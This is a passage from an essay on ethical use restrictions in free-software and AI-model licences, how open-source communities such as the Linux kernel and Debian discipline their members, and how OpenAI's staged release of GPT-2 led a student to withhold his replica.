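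To explain why the GPL was not enough, Hacktivismo told a story about a free remote-control program called Grey Eminence 3000, an obvious stand-in for Back Orifice. The FBI studies the program and later announces its own secret surveillance software. If the FBI's contractor had copied the free code, the GPL might require it to publish the result, but nobody could detect the copying without seeing the secret source.

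In the GNU Project's *The HESSLA's Problems*, the Free Software Foundation called the forbidden activities inexcusable and said that if it were ever going to make an exception to its principles, it would do so here, but it refused to make one. It argued that under the GPL, someone can find a spying feature in the source code and publish a version without it, and that governments that violate human rights can use other programs or declare themselves exempt. It also pointed out that the people most likely to share Hacktivismo's goals could not contribute to its software without breaking their own principles.

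The point about removing spyware holds where users receive the source, but not for a secret program like the one in Hacktivismo's story. Hacktivismo's reply on principle was weaker. It said that the GPL already discriminates against people who want to make shared code proprietary, and that its own licence used the same method for broader aims. But the GPL puts conditions only on people who pass a program on, so anyone, even an army, can run it without meeting any conditions.

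Hacktivismo's licence also shows how hard it is to write a ban that restricts only the people it is aimed at. The clause against monitoring individuals applied to everyone, so it would seem to cover a human-rights group monitoring an abusive police officer. Another clause, presumably included because of American export law, forbade people who got the software directly from Hacktivismo to export it to nationals of Iran, Syria and five other countries. Many of those people lived under the kind of government the software was meant to help them resist.

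Neither the OSI nor Debian recognised the licence as meeting its standards. Hacktivismo published it as version 0.1 and invited comments for a version 1.0, which seems never to have appeared. Hacktivismo also advised most other authors to use the GPL.

### Asimov's First Law

The next attempt came from GPU, a small project that joined volunteers' computers over the internet into a shared supercomputer. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (August 2006) reported that its developers had added a clause to their copy of the GPL. The clause, borrowed from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, forbade anyone to run or modify the program to harm a human being, or "through inaction permit any human being to be harmed".

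Tiziano Mengotti, who had pushed for the clause, told the reporter Tina Gasperson that it was meant to prevent military use. He knew people would call this too idealistic, but he pointed to amateur radio, where nearly every operator respects a rule against commercial use. The comparison omits that governments license radio operators and can revoke their licences. His fellow developer Rene Tegel shared the sentiment but doubted that it belonged in a licence. Tegel, who is Dutch, had learned at school that an alliance of armies freed the Netherlands from the Nazis.

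Stallman told Gasperson that authors had no right to control people this way, though he thought the clause had too much legal content to disregard. Russ Nelson, a pacifist and founding board member of the OSI, sympathised. He compared the developers to people who take actions they know to be ineffectual to make clear that they won't support war. Boing Boing objected that anyone who put the code in a pacemaker would break the licence if a bug made the pacemaker fail.

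A team member who posted as dangermouse reported that members of the Free Software Foundation had written to the project, asking it to reconsider the clause or at least to stop calling the modified licence the GPL. The team then dropped the clause, released a new version under the ordinary GPL and withdrew the public versions from 0.910 to 0.934. It explained that nobody may alter the GPL and keep its name, and that SourceForge, which hosted the project for free, accepted only open-source licences. The team was too small to pay for its own hosting.

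Neither reason concerned whether the clause was right, and the developers do not seem to have changed their minds about war. According to the GPU Development Team's *GPU, a Global Processing Unit*, a guide to the code whose copyright notice runs to 2016, the project still kept its anti-military licence on file while publishing the code under the GPL alone. Since 2007 the GPL has made such additions pointless because it lets users delete any restriction an author adds, as the foundation says in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*.

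### "Good, not Evil"

Douglas Crockford wrote a shorter clause that lasted twenty years. He promoted JSON, a format that websites use to exchange data, and wrote free software for reading it. In 2002 he added one sentence to a standard permissive licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." SPDX's *JSON License* preserves the wording. He later explained, with some irony, that the president was going after evildoers and Crockford felt he should do his part.

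Many people took the sentence as a joke, but organisations that check licences had to take it seriously. Sonatype's *Use JSON?* (2012) joked that a company would need a committee of philosophers to comply. Meeker, a lawyer, says in *Good and not Evil* (2019) that her clients had been asking her for years what to do about the sentence. The Free Software Foundation held that the restriction might be unenforceable but that nobody could assume so, and it classed the licence as nonfree.

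Debian reached the same conclusion. When one of its contributors wrote to Crockford in 2010, he replied that people who could not tolerate the licence should not use the software. That year Google's Android team replaced his code with its own. IBM asked for a separate licence, and Crockford gave it and its customers, partners and "minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil. Apache's developers had treated the sentence as harmless since about 2008, but their foundation banned the licence from its projects in 2016. Jagielski (2016), in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, acknowledged that there had been no real outcry from users, but the licence lacked the OSI's approval.

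Crockford said in 2012 that the clause was "not effective at all", though it did state his intention. Bourg (2014) found in *Bug#721072* that Crockford had already dropped it from one version in 2006, which he released under Apache's licence so that an Apache project could use it. In August 2022 he gave up the clause altogether, and at his request the maintainer stleary (2022), in *#688 update copyright*, put the Java version of the library into the public domain. Programmers thanked them but pointed out that some countries, such as Japan, don't recognise the public domain in law.

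This history supports Stallman's worry that use restrictions make software harder to combine, since a nine-word clause created work for programmers for two decades. The burden fell on people who read licences carefully, and there is no sign that it fell on anyone who intended harm. However, much of the work came from the rule against use restrictions, which obliged Debian and eventually Apache to remove code that had harmed nobody. The clause was also extremely vague. A ban on a specific activity would have given IBM's lawyers less to worry about, though Debian would still have rejected it.

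### The Hippocratic License

In 2019 Coraline Ada Ehmke, a well-known Ruby programmer, published the Hippocratic License, named after the doctors' oath. It forbade using the licensed software to knowingly endanger others in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The OSI replied that neither the licence nor software under it was open source, and asked her to remove wording that might suggest otherwise.

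Ehmke rejects the idea behind Stallman's pen analogy. A later edition of her licence, quoted in LGUG2Z's *On Evils in Software Licensing*, calls the fundamental neutrality of technology a "flawed premise". In RedMonk's *Science Fiction, the Hacker Ethic, & We Just Build Hammers*, an interview about her history of responsible technology, she says that programmers use neutrality as a "moral firewall" between themselves and what people do with their work. She thinks that corporate employers twisted the hacker ethic, but that it still has value if hackers reinterpret it for the 2020s. She cites as a hero the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret because he had read H. G. Wells and foresaw the bomb.

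Szilard is an awkward example for a licence because he limited who could learn of his idea, which Stallman's principles would have allowed, rather than publishing it with conditions on its use. Ehmke also remarks that programmers now build tools for making other tools, with so many layers that it is hard to trace who is accountable. This is a fair criticism of programmers who claim neutrality to avoid responsibility, but the layers also make a use restriction harder to apply, since the author of a small library may never learn which weapon or prison system contains it.

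LGUG2Z instead complains that licences meeting the open-source standard take away an author's freedom to refuse. Nobody has to choose such a licence, but the GPU project found that a small team could lose its website by not choosing one.

The Hippocratic License reached version 3.0 but seems to have spread little beyond sympathetic projects. Its wording was one obstacle. In a lawyer's commentary, *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, Mitchell (2020) calls its opening grant of permission "legal word salad".

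### Use restrictions on AI models

Use restrictions were much more successful once people began attaching them to AI models. The volunteer initiative Responsible AI Licenses argues that researchers who publish a model lose control over how others use it, which can discourage them from publishing. Its RAIL licences ban listed uses. The open version, OpenRAIL, lets anyone use, change, share and sell a model without paying, except for the banned uses. Its promoters acknowledge that it doesn't satisfy point six of the Open Source Definition or freedom zero.

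Two well-known releases in 2022 carried such terms. They were BLOOM, a language model from the international research collaboration BigScience, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to exploit children, harass others, give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model or a retrained version must impose the same bans on the next user. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has little practical effect once someone else has a copy of the weights.

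McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories under licences of this kind by the end of 2023. Some of these researchers had helped to create the licences, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The count is weaker evidence of developers' ethics than it seems, because the thousands of people who retrained Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions.

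Companies also write their own restrictions. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbids, for example, military use and work on weapons. The Llama licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a requirement that has more to do with competition than safety.

There is very little sign that these bans are enforced, and no court seems to have ruled against anyone for using an open-weight model in a forbidden way. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back. Within days it announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Unlike Crockford, who was joking when he gave IBM permission, Meta was seriously deciding which armies could use the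 model, under a ban it had written itself. Stallman said authors should not have this kind of power over users.

Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wonders how much BigScience's licence was meant to express ethical concern and how much to pursue people who misuse a model. If the aim is expression, a non-binding request, like the one Salesforce made to users of a language model in 2019, would achieve that without breaking freedom zero. Binding terms have some uses that a request lacks, since they give a website grounds to remove a retrained model and a cautious company's lawyers will read them. But they hardly protect against a determined attacker, who can ignore them in private.

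In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called these licences unethical as well as nonfree. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation complained that they restrict users but do not require developers to release the training data, the settings or the source code. A developer can therefore call a model responsible without letting outsiders examine how it was made. Some of Slashdot's readers objected that the foundation's own licences also restrict people. One argued that software freedom looks different when a government can put AI on an armed drone, and that abuses of privacy on that scale can never be undone.

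### What open-source AI has to disclose

The foundation's complaint raises the question of what a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. For an ordinary program, the developer must publish the source code, but a model's weights don't reveal what the developer trained it on.

The OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and must publish the weights and the code used to train and run the model. The developer need not publish the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must say where to get any parts that others can obtain. The OSI lets developers withhold data because some of it, such as medical records, cannot legally or ethically be made public.

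Meta, which calls Llama open source, rejected the definition as too strict, but Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects, thought it eroded the meaning of "open source" because users can't fully study or rebuild a model without its training data. The Free Software Foundation, quoted by FOSS Force, holds that a machine-learning application is not free "unless all its training data" and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms.

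The foundation made one concession, accepting that a developer might have valid moral reasons to keep personal medical data private. It would still call the resulting system nonfree, but said that using it could be "ethically excusable". A post on the OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, cited this as evidence that the two organisations nearly agree. On medical data, they agree about what a developer should publish but differ over whether to call the result free. They disagree more in other cases, because a company with no such reason for withholding data can satisfy the OSI by describing data it could have released.

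Few companies do even that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none supplied the data recipe the OSI asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failure. The report confusingly prints the ten points of the older Open Source Definition under this finding, although they don't mention training data. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible at least for a publicly funded project.

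Mozilla's other examples show that some developers have good reasons to withhold training data. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If open source required all training data to be public, the broadcaster would have to break its promise to those communities or stop calling its models "open source".

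When developers publish their training data, outsiders can find problems that a summary would leave out. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures and their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Its makers withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. A summary saying that the pictures came from the public web would have been accurate, but nobody could have learned about the abuse images from it. Anyone checking a model's safety therefore has a reason to prefer the Free Software Foundation's stricter demand.

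The same openness had let anyone download those links before Thiel reported them. Data and training code also make it easier for anyone with the computing power to rebuild a model without its developer's limits. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the code and most of the data while keeping the weights and the most dangerous material private. Outsiders could then look for abusive images, private records or leaked test questions without getting a finished model to misuse. This would not qualify as open source under either organisation's rules, but it would let outsiders inspect far more than Stable Diffusion's list of forbidden uses does.

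## How communities discipline their own members

Free-software organisations don't tell people what they may do with a program, but they can be strict about how people behave inside a project. In Linux, for example, maintainers decide what goes into the official version and answer for it, so nobody can add a line without a maintainer's approval. Hackers have also disciplined one another when there was no shared code to protect.

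### The call to attack Iraq and China

At the end of December 1998, a hacker group called the Legions of the Underground prepared to attack Iraqi government networks. Glave (1998), in *Crackers Set Sights on Iraq*, reported that the group's 24 members had spent a night probing and mapping the networks. One member, Steve Stakton, quoted the Declaration of Independence and said the group had to do "what the government won't, and can't, do". The call to attack soon extended to China, on the grounds that both countries abused human rights.

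On 7 January 1999 a coalition of hackers condemned the plan. The signatories included the Cult of the Dead Cow and the L0pht from the United States, the Chaos Computer Club from Germany, the magazines *2600* and *Phrack*, and groups from Spain and Portugal. According to CNET reporter Mills, they opposed any threat to destroy a country's information infrastructure "for any reason". They argued that nobody could legitimately hope to improve a nation's free access to information by disabling its networks.

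The coalition thus used the belief in free information as a reason for restraint. Some of the signatories were not cautious people. The Cult of the Dead Cow had released Back Orifice only months before, and the L0pht had released its password cracker. They evidently saw a difference between publishing a tool to embarrass Microsoft and asking people to wreck a network.

Mills credits the statement with making the Legions back down, but other explanations are possible. In a statement also dated 7 January, 21 members denied that the group had ever declared war and promised not to damage either country's networks. Glave (1999) reports in *Confusion Over 'Cyberwar'* that one of them, Bronc Buster, suggested an impostor had posed as Stakton. Bronc Buster also wrote that the declaration came from a member who had since left, which is hard to reconcile with the impostor explanation. Space Rogue of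 the L0pht had heard that the Chinese government was trying to find the group, and he thought the group's members were scared.

Hackers have no common organisation, so the coalition could not expel the Legions. It could only tell them and the public that other hackers disapproved. Emmanuel Goldstein, the editor of *2600*, said the aim was to condemn the declaration and not the group. This distinction made it easier for the members to disown the plan and keep their standing.

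### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can refuse people's work as well as disapprove of their behavior. Outsiders send them proposed changes as patches, and an accepted change is called a commit. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get deliberately flawed patches past the maintainers. They sent four of these "hypocrite commits" under false names, without asking for consent.

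Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, gives the maintainers' side in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025). One of the four patches was correct because its author had misunderstood the code, and a maintainer accepted it. Maintainers rejected the other three and suggested a better solution for two of them. They did not accept a fifth patch, a genuine fix sent from the same machine, because its author was listed as "James Bond".

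When the researchers publicised a draft paper that November, other academics complained to the conference that was due to publish it. The university's ethics board seems to have exempted the work after the fact, on the grounds that it was not research on humans. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of those who had complained argued that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm. Another reader called this manufactured outrage and said that, by that standard, posting a provocative comment would require an ethics committee's approval.

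A mistaken suspicion triggered the ban five months later. On 6 April 2021 the university's researchers sent five more patches, which were of poor quality but submitted in good faith. Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. The sender denied it, but on 20 April Kroah-Hartman called for rejecting all contributions from the university. Tom's Hardware quotes him as telling the researchers, "you are not welcome here". He also said he would remove their earlier work.

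The university responded quickly. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) said that the computer science department had learned the details on 21 April and suspended the research. Two days later the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, asked the university to identify all the flawed code, withdraw the paper, and ensure ethical review and consent for future experiments on people. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper on 26 April, hours before the conference's organisers would have withdrawn it themselves.

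Meanwhile, more than eighty kernel developers rechecked 435 commits from the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Wrong and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Wrong, but already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
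| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Kroah-Hartman puts the share of incorrect commits at about 20%, but he seems to count everything outside the first row. The two rows of wrong commits total 64, about 15%. That is still a bad record for patches meant to fix problems, but the reviewers found carelessness and no sabotage. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says the four patches of August 2020 were the only deliberately incorrect ones.

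Some kernel developers thought their own community had behaved unfairly. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board had said on 22 April that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. A week later Kroah-Hartman was still posting notices that said the university's commits were made in "bad faith". The developer Pavel Machek asked whether the community owed the university an apology. Kees Cook, a member of the board, replied that the phrasing was "sub-optimal" and left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman (Cook, 2021).

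An LWN reader objected that one maintainer should not be able to ban a whole university, and that he should have taken his suspicions to the board. Others answered that a project's first duty is to its users, so it has to remove anything suspicious at once.

Rechecking the old commits was reasonable given what Kroah-Hartman knew on 20 April. Shutting out people at five campuses is harder to defend, at least beyond the first few days, because almost none of them had anything to do with the experiment.

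Regaining trust took the university a long time. The board wanted it to appoint an experienced developer to review patches before it sent them. In November 2021 a professor asked whether the group could start sending patches again, and Kroah-Hartman and Cook said no. Patches came anyway, and some were wrong. In February 2022 the university admitted that it had never held the ethics training it had promised. It brought in a kernel developer that April.

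The kernel's developers also wrote down the rule the researchers had broken. The *Researcher Guidelines* in the Linux kernel documentation explain that developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones. Anyone who wants to experiment on developers must fully inform each person involved and get their agreement.

The kernel's rule protects developers, but it also rules out surprise tests, which are the most realistic kind because real attackers don't ask permission. At other companies, a senior manager can approve a fake phishing email that the staff don't expect. AI companies can likewise agree to an attack on their systems without knowing when it will come. The kernel's rule does not allow such arrangements. Kroah-Hartman says both that the episode proved the review process works and that "We got lucky". In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door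 in xz, a compression program used across Linux. Someone had planted it after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust.

### How Debian admits its members

The kernel has no formal membership. Alex Elder, a veteran developer, explained in a talk at Minnesota, *The Linux Kernel Development Model*, that people earn trust and responsibility there through the quality of their changes. Debian relies on reputation too, but it also examines people before it lets them upload software to its archive and vote. It made the examination stricter around 2000, after rapid growth left existing members unsure whom they were working with. In the procedure that Coleman describes, an applicant has to do the following:

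1. Find an existing member who will vouch for them.
2. Meet a member in person and show proof of identity. The member then signs the applicant's encryption key, which ties later uploads to a known person.
3. Answer questions about Debian's procedures, its standard for free licences and its Social Contract, which sets out what the project promises its users and the wider free-software community.
4. Show skill, usually by preparing a piece of software for the archive and having a member check it.

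Debian's authority to punish members comes largely from its admission procedure. Members have explained the rules in their own words and agreed to them, so they can't easily call a later sanction arbitrary. The identity check makes it hard for an expelled member to return under another name. The test of skill means that the people who judge a member have done the same work. The Minnesota researchers avoided this kind of accountability by using false names, even though every kernel contributor must sign a statement vouching for their right to submit the code.

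A company that vets people before giving them a powerful AI model may also check their identity and ask what they intend to do. But its customers can't vote on the rules or help decide who gets in next. Debian's members can do both, which probably explains why people who distrust authority put up with so much checking.

### Debian's vote on language models

In August 2026 Debian's members used that right to decide whether contributors could use large language models. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) sets out eight proposals, ranging from a complete ban to permission with few conditions. Voters ranked them along with a ninth option, "None of the above", and could rank several options equally. The counting worked like this:

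1. For every pair of options, count how many ballots put one above the other. A ballot that ranks them equally counts for neither.
2. Drop any option that too few voters prefer to "None of the above". Most needed a simple majority, but the ban needed three to one.
3. Of the options left, the winner is the one that beats each of the others head to head. If there is no such option because the results run in a circle, set aside the weakest defeats until one emerges.

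Debian (2026) counted 425 votes from 1,045 developers, a turnout of about 41%. The table gives the votes for each proposal first.

| Proposal | Against "None of the above" | Against "Responsible use" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban all contributions made with AI | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2. Allow them, with conditions that include disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3. Reject language models as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
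| 4. Accept marked AI work made for Debian | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5. Responsible use | 281–126 | – |
| 6. Discourage AI, but leave it to contributors | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7. Accept no AI output as a direct contribution | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8. Discourage AI because of the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

The ban would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority. But proposal 7 would have kept AI-written code and messages out of members' direct contributions, and a majority preferred it to no decision at all. Many voters were therefore willing to accept a restriction, though more of them preferred responsible use.

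Under the winning proposal, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It expects contributors to:

- understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and correct it where necessary;
- take responsibility for its quality and avoid material whose legal status they can't reasonably justify;
- keep embargoed security reports, private messages and cryptographic keys away from outside AI services, unless they have explicit permission;
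- consult the project before making large automated changes, and have a person oversee them.

It encourages contributors to disclose AI help but doesn't require it. The second proposal, which asked for disclosure of substantial help, lost to it by 55 votes.

Supporters of stronger limits had several reasons. Ian Jackson, who seconded the ban and wrote proposal 3, cited environmental damage, the exploitation of authors and harm to the way free-software communities form, among many other objections. In proposal 7, Gard Spreemann argued more narrowly that one person can produce material quickly with AI and leave others to do the extra checking, which would erode members' trust in one another. Maintainers already swamped by AI-generated bug reports would recognise this complaint. Holger Levsen thought the climate damage was reason enough to avoid AI.

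*Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (Hertzog, 2026) shows how a member could dislike AI and still vote to allow it. Raphaël Hertzog would make language models disappear if he could. But he expected a ban to put off newcomers and drive out some existing members, though he knew others might leave if Debian allowed AI. He ranked four proposals above the eventual winner and placed the three restrictive proposals below "None of the above". He also hoped individual maintainers could still refuse AI work in their own part of the project.

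Debian's page on the vote links to the policy of Gentoo, another volunteer Linux distribution, which did ban AI contributions. Gentoo's elected council of seven adopted the ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could reconsider if a tool came along without those problems. The ban covers work contributed to Gentoo itself, so the project can still distribute programs that other people wrote with AI. Because Debian held a general vote instead, the different results don't prove that the two memberships disagree.

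Both projects depend on contributors' honesty because AI use can be hard or impossible to detect, as even Levsen acknowledged in the proposal. A dishonest contributor can ignore Gentoo's ban with little risk. Debian's rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can ask someone to explain a change and reject it if they can't. But reviewers need time to ask, and the rule doesn't address energy use or how companies obtain their training data.

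### What exclusion cannot do

A project can refuse someone's work but can't take the code away from them. Throughout the ban, anyone at Minnesota could still download the kernel, change it and publish their own version. In 2014, when Debian adopted systemd, a new program for starting and managing the system, some opponents of the change copied the whole distribution and continued developing it without systemd under the name Devuan.

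People who leave a project or are shut out of it lose its name, its reviewers and most of its users. That is a serious loss for a researcher who wants to publish or a programmer who wants others to run their code, so both have a reason to behave. The threat of exclusion does not deter someone who only wants to use a copied program to hurt people, because they never needed the project's approval.

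## GPT-2 and the student who withheld his copy

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and refused to publish the full version. It needed outsiders who might build a copy to hold back too, but it had no power over them comparable to Debian's power to expel a member or the Linux maintainers' power to reject a patch. One of these outsiders was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who called himself a "curious hacker". He built a copy, announced that he would publish it, and then changed his mind. The most detailed account is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research between 2019 and 2021.

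### A model released in stages

GPT-2 could continue almost any text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. The company's showpiece example began with a two-sentence prompt about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it in the style of a news report and invented an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez, but it also gave the unicorns four horns. People often needed several attempts to get a result as good as this one.

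OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, which differed in their number of weights (also called parameters), and at first published only the smallest. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger versions an "experiment in responsible disclosure", after the way security researchers handle flaws, and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted staged release for the rest.

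| Month in 2019 | Version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (OpenAI first said 117 million) |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the worry grew as staff played with the model. Cameron remembered sitting in an airport, generating false stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being startled by how good they were. But Cameron also called the decision symbolic. Staff expected progress to speed up and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before doing so became really important. They were also in a hurry because Google researchers had just listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a model of their own.

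The comparison with security was loose. No patch could protect the public from convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no deadline for release. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

### What people said at the time

Many academics thought OpenAI was advertising itself. Reporters had tried the model before other scientists could. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, adding, "So it's dangerous now". A laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and Shevlane thinks the academics' suspicion was almost inevitable in a field where most papers make small advances and people compete for credit.

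Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more careful case against OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He accepted that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had made AI research move so quickly. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

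Zhang's argument supports publicising what GPT-2 could do more strongly than it supports releasing the weights. OpenAI had already publicised the model's abilities, and its critics thought they got too much attention. His request for a date is harder to rebut, since OpenAI could have set a deadline, as security researchers do.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, could not decide. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 to train in a month, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He therefore expected the secret to last at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. He also did not want AI researchers to get into the habit of releasing dangerous things without warning. But he thought the likeliest serious abuser was a foreign government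 trying to swing an election, which could easily find $100,000, while small organizations that might help build defenses could not. Howard's point about governments is persuasive, but a delay could still hinder spammers and others with less money.

### The copy made in Munich

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had seen OpenAI's refusal as corporate greed, "a big entity that's hoarding information". He also found the secrecy exciting. He said OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "a myth", and added, "It was much cooler to do something scary". He thought this mystique would put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect.

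Levy's hackers at MIT reacted to locked doors in much the same way. OpenAI wanted to warn the public about the model without anyone copying it, but the warning made copying more attractive. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each withheld models over the following year with far less publicity. That probably made copying less tempting to hackers, but it also warned fewer people.

The work took Leahy about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and he wrote the rest. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he says that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money. He got the computing power from a Google programme that lends researchers its specialised AI chips, called TPUs, for free. The first ones were too weak, and he had more or less given up when the Google team wrote to ask how he was finding them. He mentioned that he was trying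 to copy GPT-2 and would need a full "pod", a large group of chips working together, and Google gave him one. He later valued the computing he had used at about $43,000.

On 6 June Leahy (2019) published two long posts about the project. He wrote that he would release the full-size copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already posted his code, instructions for rebuilding the training data, and a medium-sized model slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released. The only decision left was whether to publish the full-size model's weights.

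Leahy invited strangers to argue with him, much as Debian's developers argue with one another. He thought most of those who answered supported him. His correspondents included cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a critic from a Spanish website about motherhood.

### Two conversations

Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he published his plan, and the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. He had imagined the company as a behemoth but found that its people were "just dudes". Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, citing, for example, Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about GPT-2 but still intended to release his copy.

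He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris did not try to convince him that GPT-2 was dangerous. As Shevlane reports it, the argument ran roughly like this:

1. Releasing the copy would probably do little direct harm, because a machine that babbles is a small threat.
2. Later AI systems could be far more dangerous, and their makers will need time to check them before release.
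3. Laboratories are less likely to take that time if others punish them for waiting.
4. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make waiting normal, so it deserved support even if GPT-2 was harmless.

Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. He told Shevlane that the existing rule among researchers was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June, a week after announcing the release, he called it off in an essay titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*.

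Clark had asked Leahy to accept a company's estimate of a danger he had no good way to check. Shlegeris's argument did not require that trust, because it held even if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2. He asked Leahy to protect other researchers' freedom to take their time. Someone who distrusts authority probably finds that easier to accept. The first conversation had also made Leahy think better of OpenAI, which may have made him more receptive to Shlegeris's argument.

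The argument has a serious weakness. If researchers should respect a laboratory's caution even when the danger is imaginary, a company can protect a commercial lead by calling its products dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI was raising capital and moving away from non-profit status, so critics had some reason to wonder whether it was doing this. A norm of waiting is safer if the wait has a limit and outsiders can examine the claim of danger. Leahy's decision to withhold his copy had neither safeguard, though he could reverse it at any time.

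### A weak copy and a symbolic act

Leahy's copy turned out to be bad. He explains in *Addendum*, published the same day as his change of mind, that he had made beginner's mistakes in measuring its quality and had rushed to announce it. OpenAI helped him to measure it properly. The usual score is perplexity, which shows how badly real text surprises a model. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a text with N words, then:

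perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 9 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among nine equally likely words. Lower is better. Leahy gives results on three standard collections of text:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The student did not think his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. Publishing it would therefore have given an ordinary spammer nothing useful.

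Given this, a less generous explanation of what he did is possible. He had told the world that he had a powerful model, then found that he did not. An essay about restraint was a more dignified way out than a disappointing release. Important people had also started taking him seriously, which is pleasant for a student.

The two conversations are some evidence against this explanation. OpenAI was famous and treated Leahy with respect, and he still meant to release the model after talking to its staff. But he greatly admired MIRI, so attention from MIRI may have counted for more. Withholding the copy also had some point, even though the copy was weak. Leahy believed that he had found its faults, that they were easy to fix, and that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his version.

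Withholding the copy was certainly symbolic, but Shlegeris's whole argument was about the example it would set, and OpenAI's staff had described their own decision in similar terms. We can't tell from his case whether Leahy would have held back a copy that worked, when publishing it would have made him the student who matched OpenAI. But it shows that a hacker who at first resented a restriction could come to support it after open argument, without threats or payment.

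### Others who could copy GPT-2

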